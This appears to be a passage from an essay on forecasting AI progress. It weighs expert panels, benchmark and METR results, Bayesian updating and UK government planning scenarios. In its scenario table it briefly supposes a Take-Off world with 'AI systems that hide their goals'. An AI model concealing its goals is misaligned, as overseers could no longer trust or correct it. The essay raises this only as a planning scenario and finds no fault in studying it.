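Experts did not expect people to feel much better about their lives. People's average rating of their lives worldwide, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whatever the scenario. Respondents noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the score much. The score may not respond to AI either, so the forecast is weak evidence that rapid progress would do people little good.

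The same person can forecast a life expectancy of 95 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, so someone who planned around the median outcomes alone would miss the danger.

### Why a conditional forecast is not an estimate of cause

Readers could easily mistake the gap between the rapid and slow forecasts in all these comparisons for the effect of AI alone. Karger and colleagues warn in a footnote that the gap is not "a cleanly identified causal effect", because rapid and slow worlds probably differ in other ways too, but they come close to treating it as one when they estimate job losses. Economists expect 55.0% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. Applied to about 270 million adults, this 4.2-point gap is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

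An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter in the earlier case of a boom that pays for more AI research. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a boom. Without rapid AI progress, growth is 3% with a boom and 2% without one, and rapid progress adds half a percentage point in either case. The chance of rapid progress is 24% with a boom and 4% without, so the overall chance is 14%, the same as the economists' average.

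- If progress is rapid, there was probably a boom. Its probability is 0.12 / 0.14, or 86%, so expected growth is 2 + 0.86 + 0.5, or about 3.4%.
- If progress is not rapid, the probability of a boom is 0.38 / 0.86, or 44%, so expected growth is about 2.4%.

The gap is 0.9 points, although AI adds only 0.5 points. These conditional forecasts are close to the economists' forecasts, so a panel that believed AI would add only 0.5 points could have given almost the same answers.

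The gap can also understate what AI contributes to growth. If a war led governments to speed up AI research while damaging the economy, rapid progress would tend to come with low growth.

The same problem affects the forecasts of catastrophe. In the ninth LEAP wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Strict governments could make both rapid progress and a catastrophe less likely. Part of the fivefold difference in risk might then reflect government policy rather than the speed of AI, and slowing AI by other means would reduce the risk by less than the table suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its questions "partially identify" the added risk.

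One of its results shows that scenarios carry information about more than AI in 2030. The median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. But the forecasts for 2026 also differed, at $25 billion and $31 billion, even though the survey took place in the middle of that year. Since AI in 2030 can't cause fraud in 2026, respondents must have taken "rapid progress by 2030" as a clue about the present, perhaps that AI was already improving faster or helping criminals more than they had thought.

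Researchers could test for this by asking about something that AI can hardly have affected, such as growth in a quarter that has ended but has no published figure yet. Any gap between the scenarios would have to come from other differences that respondents associate with them. A large gap would be a reason not to read the other answers as effects of AI.

Researchers could also ask a causal question: "Suppose an unexpected technical discovery in 2028 leads to rapid progress, and everything else up to that point is as you would otherwise expect. What will growth be?" This wording stops respondents from inferring from the rapid progress that there had also been a boom or a war. Nobody could score the answers, because at most one of the worlds being compared will exist, so the causal question should accompany the ordinary conditional question rather than replace it. A government needs the ordinary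 question to prepare for whatever conditions would accompany rapid progress, and the causal question to decide whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

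## Checking the forecasts against what has happened

The outcome in 2030 cannot refute a 20% forecast of rapid progress, because 20% allows for either result, but shorter-term forecasts can be checked sooner. LEAP's panellists and similar groups have also forecast benchmark scores, mathematical proofs and the length of the tasks AI can complete, and some of those results are now known.

Suppose a panel gives each of 20 unrelated events a 20% chance. If the panel is well calibrated, about four should happen, and the chance of eight or more is only 3%. If each event really has a 40% chance, the chance of eight or more is 58%, about 18 times as high. But AI questions are seldom unrelated, so 20 of them may provide no more evidence than a handful of independent ones.

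### Forecasts made between 2022 and 2025

The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. Four of the 38 were about the abilities of AI systems. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

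| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters missed by more. How much this should raise trust in the experts depends on whether the four results are independent evidence. If they are, multiplying the figures in each column favours the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, the column averages favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The second ratio is probably closer to the truth.

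Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups were too optimistic about this technology, so they were not simply wary of new technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

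A different crowd did much better on AI benchmarks. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI published the results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
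|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

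The benchmark forecasts were close on the whole, though one was too high. Revenue was greatly underestimated, even by people who were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But tripling an up-to-date figure of about $6.4 billion in a year would still have given only $19 billion.

LEAP's early results look more like the tournament's. On the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030, but a model matched the 2030 forecast almost immediately. Under the question's rules, the Forecasting Research Institute will count a score of at least 33%.

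Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts includes Todd's own misses. Todd had predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

The median LEAP expert forecast a FrontierMath score of 75% by the end of 2030, excluding the benchmark's hardest tier. If Todd's figure of 94% also excludes that tier, AI passed the forecast score more than four years early.

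### METR's time horizon

Forecasts of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, went out of date even faster. In the eighth LEAP wave, the median forecasts for the end of 2026, at 80% success, were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, that was already within the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months left in the year.

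Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took its figures from METR's public data file on 6 October and found that the last logged update was from 8 May. This gap of nearly five months does not mean that progress stopped. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements can lag well behind a model's release and that METR skips some models altogether.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update METR published on 20 November, which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months. At that rate, the May record would grow to about 12 hours by the end of 2026. With a doubling time of seven months, it would still reach almost seven hours,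 twice the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. At these rates, the record would reach eight hours between October 2026 and February 2027, while the median expert expected that in 2030. These are extrapolations, but growth would have had to nearly stop in May for the experts' 2026 forecast to be right.

The meaning of such a horizon is less certain than its growth rate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% success to be 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left that could help find its limit.

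*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the May record between about 1.3 and 7 hours.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster could have had a good reason to expect a slowdown, but AI still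 advanced from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The Millennium Prize question

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each one. Only one had been solved when LEAP's experts considered them in August and September 2025. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially assisting in solving one, by the end of 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

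AI has since solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Computers have checked every step of both proofs.

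The 60% forecast for 2040 was reasonable, since an event with a 60% chance should happen more often than not, but the timing was surprising. If the 10% chance by the end of 2027 is spread evenly over the period, the chance by November 2026 is only about 5%, and that is for one problem rather than two.

Yet the question may resolve "No" for 2027, whatever mathematicians believe. Under the terms written by Murphy and colleagues, it can resolve "Yes" only if the Clay institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one with substantial help from AI.

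The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution for the prize only after a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. A paper published today therefore could not be considered before December 2028. The one prize awarded so far came more than seven years after publication.

LEAP's terms require only a report that a solution exists, not a prize, so an early statement from the institute could be enough. The institute has not yet made a decision. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as calling the proof "an announcement of historic significance" while noting that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". If the institute waits until 2029, an expert who gave 10% for 2027 will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01, even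 though the proofs appeared in 2026.

Many of the experts who gave low forecasts had pointed out that the two-year wait made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible, however good AI became. Their answers were partly about the institute's procedures, so it would be unfair to treat every 10% forecast as a judgment about mathematics.

Other reasons for low forecasts have held up poorly. One expert wrote that current AI could not do creative mathematical work of this kind at all. Another cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Experts with high forecasts noted that a computer can check a proof and that Navier–Stokes in particular might suit AI. Many also cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a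 half. A different company solved one at about the time he predicted.

LEAP's terms set a second condition for work that people do with AI's help. Most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that it "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The Riemann proof should meet this condition, since the problem had gone unsolved for more than 160 years and Alpöge has said that Claude often outpaced him.

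The Navier–Stokes case is less clear. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how the AI agents built on a strategy by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The pair had already produced infinite speeds, but only with an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the prize requires a smooth one. Someone could argue that they would have closed this gap themselves in time. The panel might not have to settle that question, because about 10,000 agents found the final proof in 88 hours, which looks more like a solution by AI than one by people with assistance.

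Other forecasters, like LEAP's panel, expected a longer wait. In June 2026, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) showed a median date of December 2035 for a solution found independently by AI to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people had answered, and the journal requirement adds some delay, but the first proof came less than three months later.

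### What exists in December 2026

Unlike the forecasts above, which concern single measures, the scenarios describe many abilities at once, and an ability counts only if it is cheap and reliable. The table compares the scenario texts with AI in December 2026. Its entries are judgments, and those for creative work are the weakest because there is no agreed test of whether a novel deserves a prize.

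| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Exists, and AI has gone beyond it in mathematics | Disputed outside mathematics | Partly exists in mathematics, at a disputed cost; nothing comparable in materials or medicine |
| Software | Exists on tests | Disputed | Does not exist |
| Assistance and customer service | Mostly exists | Disputed, especially for projects lasting several days | Does not exist |
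| Creative work | Probably exists for songs and short stories | Disputed for novels | Not demonstrated |
| Factory robots | Exist | Disputed, with early signs | Do not exist |
| Household robots | Disputed | Do not exist | Do not exist |
| Driving | Matches the present | Level-5 cars do not exist | Do not exist |

Research has moved furthest beyond the slow scenario, in which AI "rarely produce[s] novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems" and nearly all breakthroughs come from laboratories run by people. That is no longer true of mathematics, and physics may be following. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them largely on its own.

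Whether the Navier–Stokes proof counts as a rapid-scenario achievement depends on how the cost rule is read. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing bill at several million dollars. A mathematician paid $100 an hour would earn $8,800 in 88 hours, so under a literal reading the proof was hundreds of times too expensive. But if each of the 10,000 agents counts as a worker, they worked up to 880,000 hours, and a $3 million bill comes to about $3.40 an hour. The rule was probably not written with 10,000 simultaneous workers in mind.

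In software, the slow scenario requires AI to handle about half of freelance jobs that take eight hours. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% success suggests that AI reached that level on tests in February 2026. The moderate scenario requires AI to handle almost all jobs of up to five days, or about 40 hours. The May record at 80% success was far below that. Newer models are stronger, but tests also overstate how well AI does real work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish. Naam's main evidence is internal OpenAI data, in which the length of real tasks that AI could finish at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

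AI is weakest where nobody can quickly check the answer. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

An earlier METR experiment compared the gains that AI models and people achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, so they should gain about 4% with the same budget. The two best models gained 1% and 1.5%. Stronger models have since overtaken both, so the gap may now be smaller.

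Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress, but that there were signs they would soon matter more. The "autonomous researchers" of the rapid scenario therefore exist only for well-defined problems with checkable answers.

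Robots have improved but remain well behind. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, can control robots on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, including unscrewing a bottle cap. These are the first signs that robots can adapt to new tasks without extensive reprogramming, as factory robots must in the moderate scenario.

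Homes are harder for robots to work in than production lines. A robot that handles each dish correctly 96% of the time would get through a load of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time. That might be good enough for the slow scenario, in which a person may step in occasionally. The moderate scenario requires a robot that works in any US home without guidance, and no current robot does this.

If progress stopped today, a judge who weighted every row of the table equally would probably place the world between the slow and moderate scenarios. One who cared mostly about research and software would choose moderate. Hardly anyone would choose rapid, but four years remain, and AI has achieved some of the items that were hardest for it in 2025 before some of the easier ones.

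### Turning surprises into a new probability

Bayes' rule revises the 20% by multiplying the odds of rapid progress by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the new evidence if progress is going to be rapid, divided by its probability if not. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If the events of 2026 were four times as likely in a world heading for rapid progress as in one that was not, the odds become 4 to 4, or 50%.

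| Likelihood ratio | New probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |

Although the arithmetic is certain, forecasters have to use judgment to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an event if progress is rapid divided by its probability if progress is moderate. They can't observe many worlds of each kind and count how often AI proved the Riemann hypothesis by 2026. They have to imagine both cases, and most of the disagreement will be about the moderate one.

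Suppose a forecaster starts at 30% for slow progress, 50% for moderate and 20% for rapid, and thinks the year's events had a 5% chance in a slow world, 21% in a moderate one and 60% in a rapid one. The weighted average for the two slower worlds is (0.3 × 5% + 0.5 × 21%) / 0.8, or 15%, so the events were 4 times as likely in a rapid world as in a slower one. The new probabilities are 6% for slow, 44% for moderate and 50% for rapid.

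A second forecaster thinks AI would have become very strong at mathematics even under moderate progress, because proofs are easy to check, and so raises the 21% to 60%. The ratio falls to about 1.5. The probability of slow progress drops to 3%, but moderate progress rises to 69% and rapid progress only to 28%. Both forecasters now consider slow progress unlikely, but they disagree about whether the proofs help distinguish rapid progress from moderate. The second has a good case, since the moderate scenario allows AI to be very strong in some fields.

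A forecaster can overstate the ratio in several ways. The 20% dates from February and March 2026, so only later evidence should count, which excludes the Olympiad medal and the early coding results because they were already public. It is also easy to count related evidence twice. Applying a ratio of 4 once for Navier–Stokes and again for Riemann would give 80%, but much of what made the first proof possible also made the second likely. Disappointments must also count. If useless AI-designed tests and clumsy household robots were half as likely in a rapid world as in a slower one, they would lower the 50% to 33%.

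Surprising benchmark results may not extend to the whole scenario, because companies can train models directly on problems with checkable answers, and much of the scenario consists of work that lacks such answers. Accuracy on short-run forecasts also does not seem to show who is right about longer-term changes. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast benchmarks no better than people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risks.

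There are also reasons to think the surprise extends beyond benchmarks. Revenue beat the forecasts by even more than benchmark scores did, which suggests that customers find the models useful in practice, although revenue also depends on adoption. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before matters more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Faster research could eventually help the fields that lag behind, including robotics. But METR's figure is also based on tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that it may overstate the real improvement.

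The evidence since March probably supports a ratio between 1.5 and 4, which would put the probability of rapid progress between 27% and 50%. A panel could improve on that guess by committing to its estimates in advance. Researchers could ask each member how likely a given event is by the end of 2027 in a slow, a moderate and a rapid world. A household robot that works unsupervised in unfamiliar homes would be a good event to ask about, and so would an AI-designed test that METR's staff decide to use. At the end of 2027, researchers could calculate the ratio from the members' earlier answers, so nobody could adjust it to suit the result.

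## Using scenario probabilities in planning

The UK government plans for AI with scenarios that have no probabilities. GO-Science, the government's science office, published its latest set in June 2026 so that officials in every department could test policies against the same futures. It considers estimating likelihood outside the project's scope. The five scenarios follow three trajectories, in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

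| Trajectory | What AI can do | Scenario | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Limited adoption, small economic gains, few serious harms |
| Slowed | The same | Open Frontier | Freely available models nearly match the best ones, and misuse spreads |
| Continued | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | An economic boom, with people still involved in most tasks |
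| Continued | The same | Transformation Economy | AI displaces many office workers, and most profits go overseas |
| Taken off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | An arms race, and AI systems that hide their goals |

GO-Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It discarded the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to find the five most varied and informative. For 2026 the team rewrote every scenario and made job losses a separate uncertainty from adoption, because AI can be widely used without replacing many workers.

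The scenarios assume no new action by the UK government, so officials can add a policy to each one and check whether it would achieve its aim. GO-Science also recommends the scenarios for contingency planning and early warning, and encourages departments to work out the details for their own fields.

Take-Off is the only scenario with very rapid progress, and it also involves AI with hidden goals. A department therefore can't use the scenarios to test a policy for a world where AI is extremely capable and mostly safe. An official who finds hidden goals far-fetched may also dismiss rapid progress.

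Officials should not simply give Take-Off the 20% that LEAP's experts gave rapid progress. That figure covers every outcome closest to LEAP's rapid scenario, with or without an arms race. The two sets of scenarios also assume different levels of AI capability in their slowest cases. AI writes nearly all code in GO-Science's slowest trajectory, while LEAP's slow scenario requires it to handle only about half of day-long freelance software jobs.

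### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

GO-Science argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown. The Centre for Future Generations left probabilities out of its scenarios, and planners at the oil company Shell usually do the same. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted Shell's approach in 2000. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presents 40 scenarios, calls them all equally valid and assigns no probabilities. Yet emissions in 2100 are 5.2 billion tonnes of carbon in one of the main scenarios and 30 billion in another, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review for the US Climate Change Science Program.

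The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people must know how likely warming is before they can combat it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises another part of the argument, that if experts don't estimate the probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the techniques experts use to control bias. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, argued instead in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

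As Schneider predicted, many users assumed the probabilities they needed, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*, for example by counting scenarios or by treating every emissions level in the range as equally likely. With the UK set, counting scenarios gives Take-Off a 20% chance and counting trajectories gives it 33%, but neither number is based on evidence about AI.

Extreme scenarios without probabilities are also easy to misread. In 2003, consultants wrote a worst-case scenario of abrupt climate change for a planning office in the US Department of Defense without saying how likely it was. In 2004, a newspaper claimed to have obtained the report secretly, and other coverage suggested that the government had suppressed it because it called for urgent action. The department had to explain that the report was speculative and did not represent US policy.

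Scenarios have no clear boundaries, which is the best argument against giving them probabilities. Nobody can say exactly where "considerable" job displacement begins, so it is unclear which possible worlds a probability would cover. The best-match rule solves much of this problem by assigning every possible world to the one scenario it fits best.

Another objection is that a forecast can change what it predicts. If a government reads that rapid progress is likely and restricts AI, progress may slow. The 20% from LEAP already includes the chance the experts saw of governments doing this, so the chance of rapid progress if a government does nothing may be higher than 20%. A hospital or school has little influence over the pace of AI, so it can use the 20% without this problem.

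*Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when scenarios mainly describe one quantity and weakest when they are complex stories. Probabilities are also more useful when the scenarios have many different users, who can't all question the developers. By these standards, GO-Science would do best to publish probabilities for the three trajectories, which differ mainly in how capable AI is, but not for its five stories.

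### When 14% and 23% lead to different decisions

How precise a probability must be depends on the decision. Suppose preparing for rapid progress costs *C* whether or not that progress happens, and prevents a loss of *L* if it does. If the probability of rapid progress is *p*, preparing prevents an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Preparing is therefore worthwhile on average if *p* × *L* is more than *C*, which means *p* > *C*/*L*.

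The table applies this rule to a loss of $100 million, using the economists' average of 14% from the economic effects survey and the LEAP experts' 23% from 2025.

| Cost of preparing | Threshold (*C*/*L*) | Average gain at 14% | Average gain at 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2% | $12 million | $21 million |
| $15 million | 15% | –$1 million | $8 million |
| $50 million | 50% | –$36 million | –$27 million |

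The two estimates lead to opposite decisions only in the middle row, and even there, finding out which is right is worth little. If each is equally likely to be right, the average probability is 18.5%, and preparing gains $3.5 million on average. Someone who knew which was right would prepare only if it was the 23% estimate, gaining $8 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $4 million on average. Knowing which estimate is right is therefore worth $0.5 million.

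Knowing whether progress will be rapid is worth much more than having a better probability. A planner who knew would spend the $15 million only when it was needed, for an average gain of 0.185 × $85 million, or $15.7 million. That is $12.2 million more than the average gain from preparing without knowing. Early warning could therefore be worth about 24 times as much as a better probability, as long as it comes early enough to act on.

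The rule also depends on the size of the loss, which is often harder to estimate than the probability. The two estimates of *p* differ by a factor of 1.6, while estimates of a loss that has never happened could easily differ by a factor of ten. *L* should include only the loss that preparing would prevent. If preparing would prevent half of the $100 million loss, the threshold in the middle row rises to 30%, and neither estimate of *p* justifies it.

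The probability also has to be that of the event that causes the loss. A ministry worried about clerical jobs has little reason to care whether robots can do plumbing, and AI could replace many clerks even in the moderate scenario. So the ministry's *p* might be well above the panel's figure for rapid progress.

The evidence from 2026 may have settled the middle row, because it suggests a probability of 27–50%, which is above the 15% threshold. The disagreement now matters more for decisions with a threshold of about 35%. For losses that a country could not recover from, such as a global catastrophe, comparing averages probably leads to too little preparation. People often pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss, and for the same reason a government might prepare even when *p* is below *C*/*L*.

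### Choosing what works tolerably in every scenario

The cost-loss rule turns a probability into a decision. In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) call this approach "predict-then-act". They consider it useful for well-defined problems but risky when people can't agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. Decision-makers also tend to believe the experts whose probabilities fit their own values and priorities.

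Their alternative starts with the available policies and looks for the futures in which each one fails. RAND, a US research organisation, developed this approach into "robust decision making". In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), RAND's Robert Lempert describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts typically use a computer to test each policy in a very large number of possible futures. They then work out what the failures have in common, improve the policy and test it again.

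In an invented example, a government is deciding how to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Costs are in billions of dollars and include both spending on the policy and the economic damage that remains.

| Policy | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 12 | 100 | 70 |
| Start a full programme now | 25 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Start a small programme that can expand | 3 | 10 | 45 | 15 |

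A policy's "regret" is the difference between its cost and the lowest cost available in the same scenario. If progress is rapid, waiting costs $100 billion and the full programme costs $30 billion, so the regret from waiting is $70 billion. The small programme is the most robust choice because its regret is never more than $15 billion.

Planners can then use probabilities to check how secure that choice is. If slow and moderate progress are equally likely, the small programme has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of rapid progress is between about 1% and 55%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 50% can therefore support the same policy. Lempert and colleagues describe a climate policy study that reported its results this way, as estimates of how likely severe climate damage and high climate variability would have to be before another strategy became better.

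The conclusion depends on the numbers in the table. The small programme costs $45 billion under rapid progress only if the government can expand it in time. If it can't, and the cost is $90 billion, the small programme's largest regret rises to $60 billion and the full programme becomes the more robust choice. In that case, the full programme has the lower expected cost once the chance of rapid progress is above about 24%, so the forecasters' disagreement matters again.

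Robust decision making still requires judgment about which futures to include. Analysts can make an expensive policy look robust by adding a terrible enough scenario, or a cheap one by leaving such scenarios out. Lempert and colleagues accept that robust decision making is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act, and recommend asking which plausible futures and strategies the analysts have neglected.

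*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using the method for AI, with thousands of computer-generated scenarios. This will be harder than for climate policy, where researchers can vary the inputs to well-tested physical models. There is no comparable model of how AI affects society, so a thousand AI scenarios could easily repeat the same few assumptions.

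### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

A programme that can expand needs a rule for when to expand. Planners use "signposts", observations that trigger an action they have already agreed on. They list the assumptions that would ruin the plan if false, then choose signposts that would show each assumption failing. Agreeing on signposts early matters because officials who wait for the evidence before deciding what counts can keep asking for more.

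Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports on a meeting where experts and two members of the US Congress discussed warning signs of more general and autonomous AI. A government's signposts for the employment programme might look like this:

| Signpost | Action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably completes software jobs of a set length | Expand support for programmers | Tests are tidier than real jobs |
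| A household robot works unsupervised in unfamiliar homes | Extend the programme to manual workers | May come long after office jobs are affected |
| Employment among people aged 25–54 falls sharply without a recession | Start wider income support | Appears only once the harm has begun |

A good signpost can also make disagreements about probability less important. Suppose a signpost would appear in 80% of worlds with rapid progress and 20% of others. If it appears, someone who started at 14% should move to 39%, and someone who started at 23% should move to 54%. If it doesn't, they should move to 4% and 7% respectively. If the threshold for preparing is 15%, both would prepare if they saw the signpost and hold off if they didn't, so they can agree on a plan today even though their probabilities differ.

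The trigger must also allow for preparation time. Suppose a government expects serious job losses once AI can do 40-hour software tasks with 80% success, and needs 12 months to expand its programme. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, it will double three times in that time, so the government must start the expansion when AI can do 5-hour tasks (40 / 2³). If the doubling time is seven months, the government can wait until AI can do tasks of about 12 hours.

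METR's record in May 2026 was just over three hours. If that doubled every four months, AI would have passed the five-hour trigger by about August. A government that set its signpost at 40 hours because the harm begins there would be a year late.

### Preparing early for a less likely world

If progress is slow, governments will have years to learn what AI does and correct their mistakes, but if it is rapid, they may have to rely on whatever they have already built. This is a reason to put more effort into preparing for rapid progress than its probability alone would suggest. The cost-loss example shows the limits of this argument.

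Preparing still costs $15 million, and doing it now would prevent a $100 million loss if progress is rapid. The government can also wait a year, until it knows whether progress will be rapid. Waiting saves the $15 million if progress turns out to be slower, but late preparation prevents only a share *a* of the loss. With a 20% chance of rapid progress, preparing now gains $5 million on average, while waiting gains 0.2 × (100*a* – 15) million. Waiting is better if late preparation would prevent more than 40% of the loss. With a 40% chance of rapid progress, late preparation would have to prevent more than 77.5%.

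The comparison overstates the case for waiting because real signposts can be wrong. But it also leaves out some drawbacks of acting early. Rules written for the AI of 2026 may not suit the AI of 2029, and a government that raises a false alarm may find it harder to get attention for its next warning. Measures that slow AI down would also delay its benefits, such as the fall in deaths from disease that LEAP's experts expect.

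Early preparation may still be useful if progress by 2030 is slow. In GO-Science's Slow Burn scenario, developers keep looking for new methods after 2030, and a sudden breakthrough could still catch institutions off guard. Preparations that last, such as a payment system or trained staff, would then help, though later than planned, while a stockpile of 2026 computer chips would not.

The best measures to start early are those that take a long time, cost little and are easy to reverse. Hiring technical staff, collecting better data on jobs and passing laws that allow emergency payments all qualify. The payments themselves can wait for a signpost. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to US national strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, arguing that the country should prioritise avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes and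 keep as many options open as possible.

### What economists and the public would support

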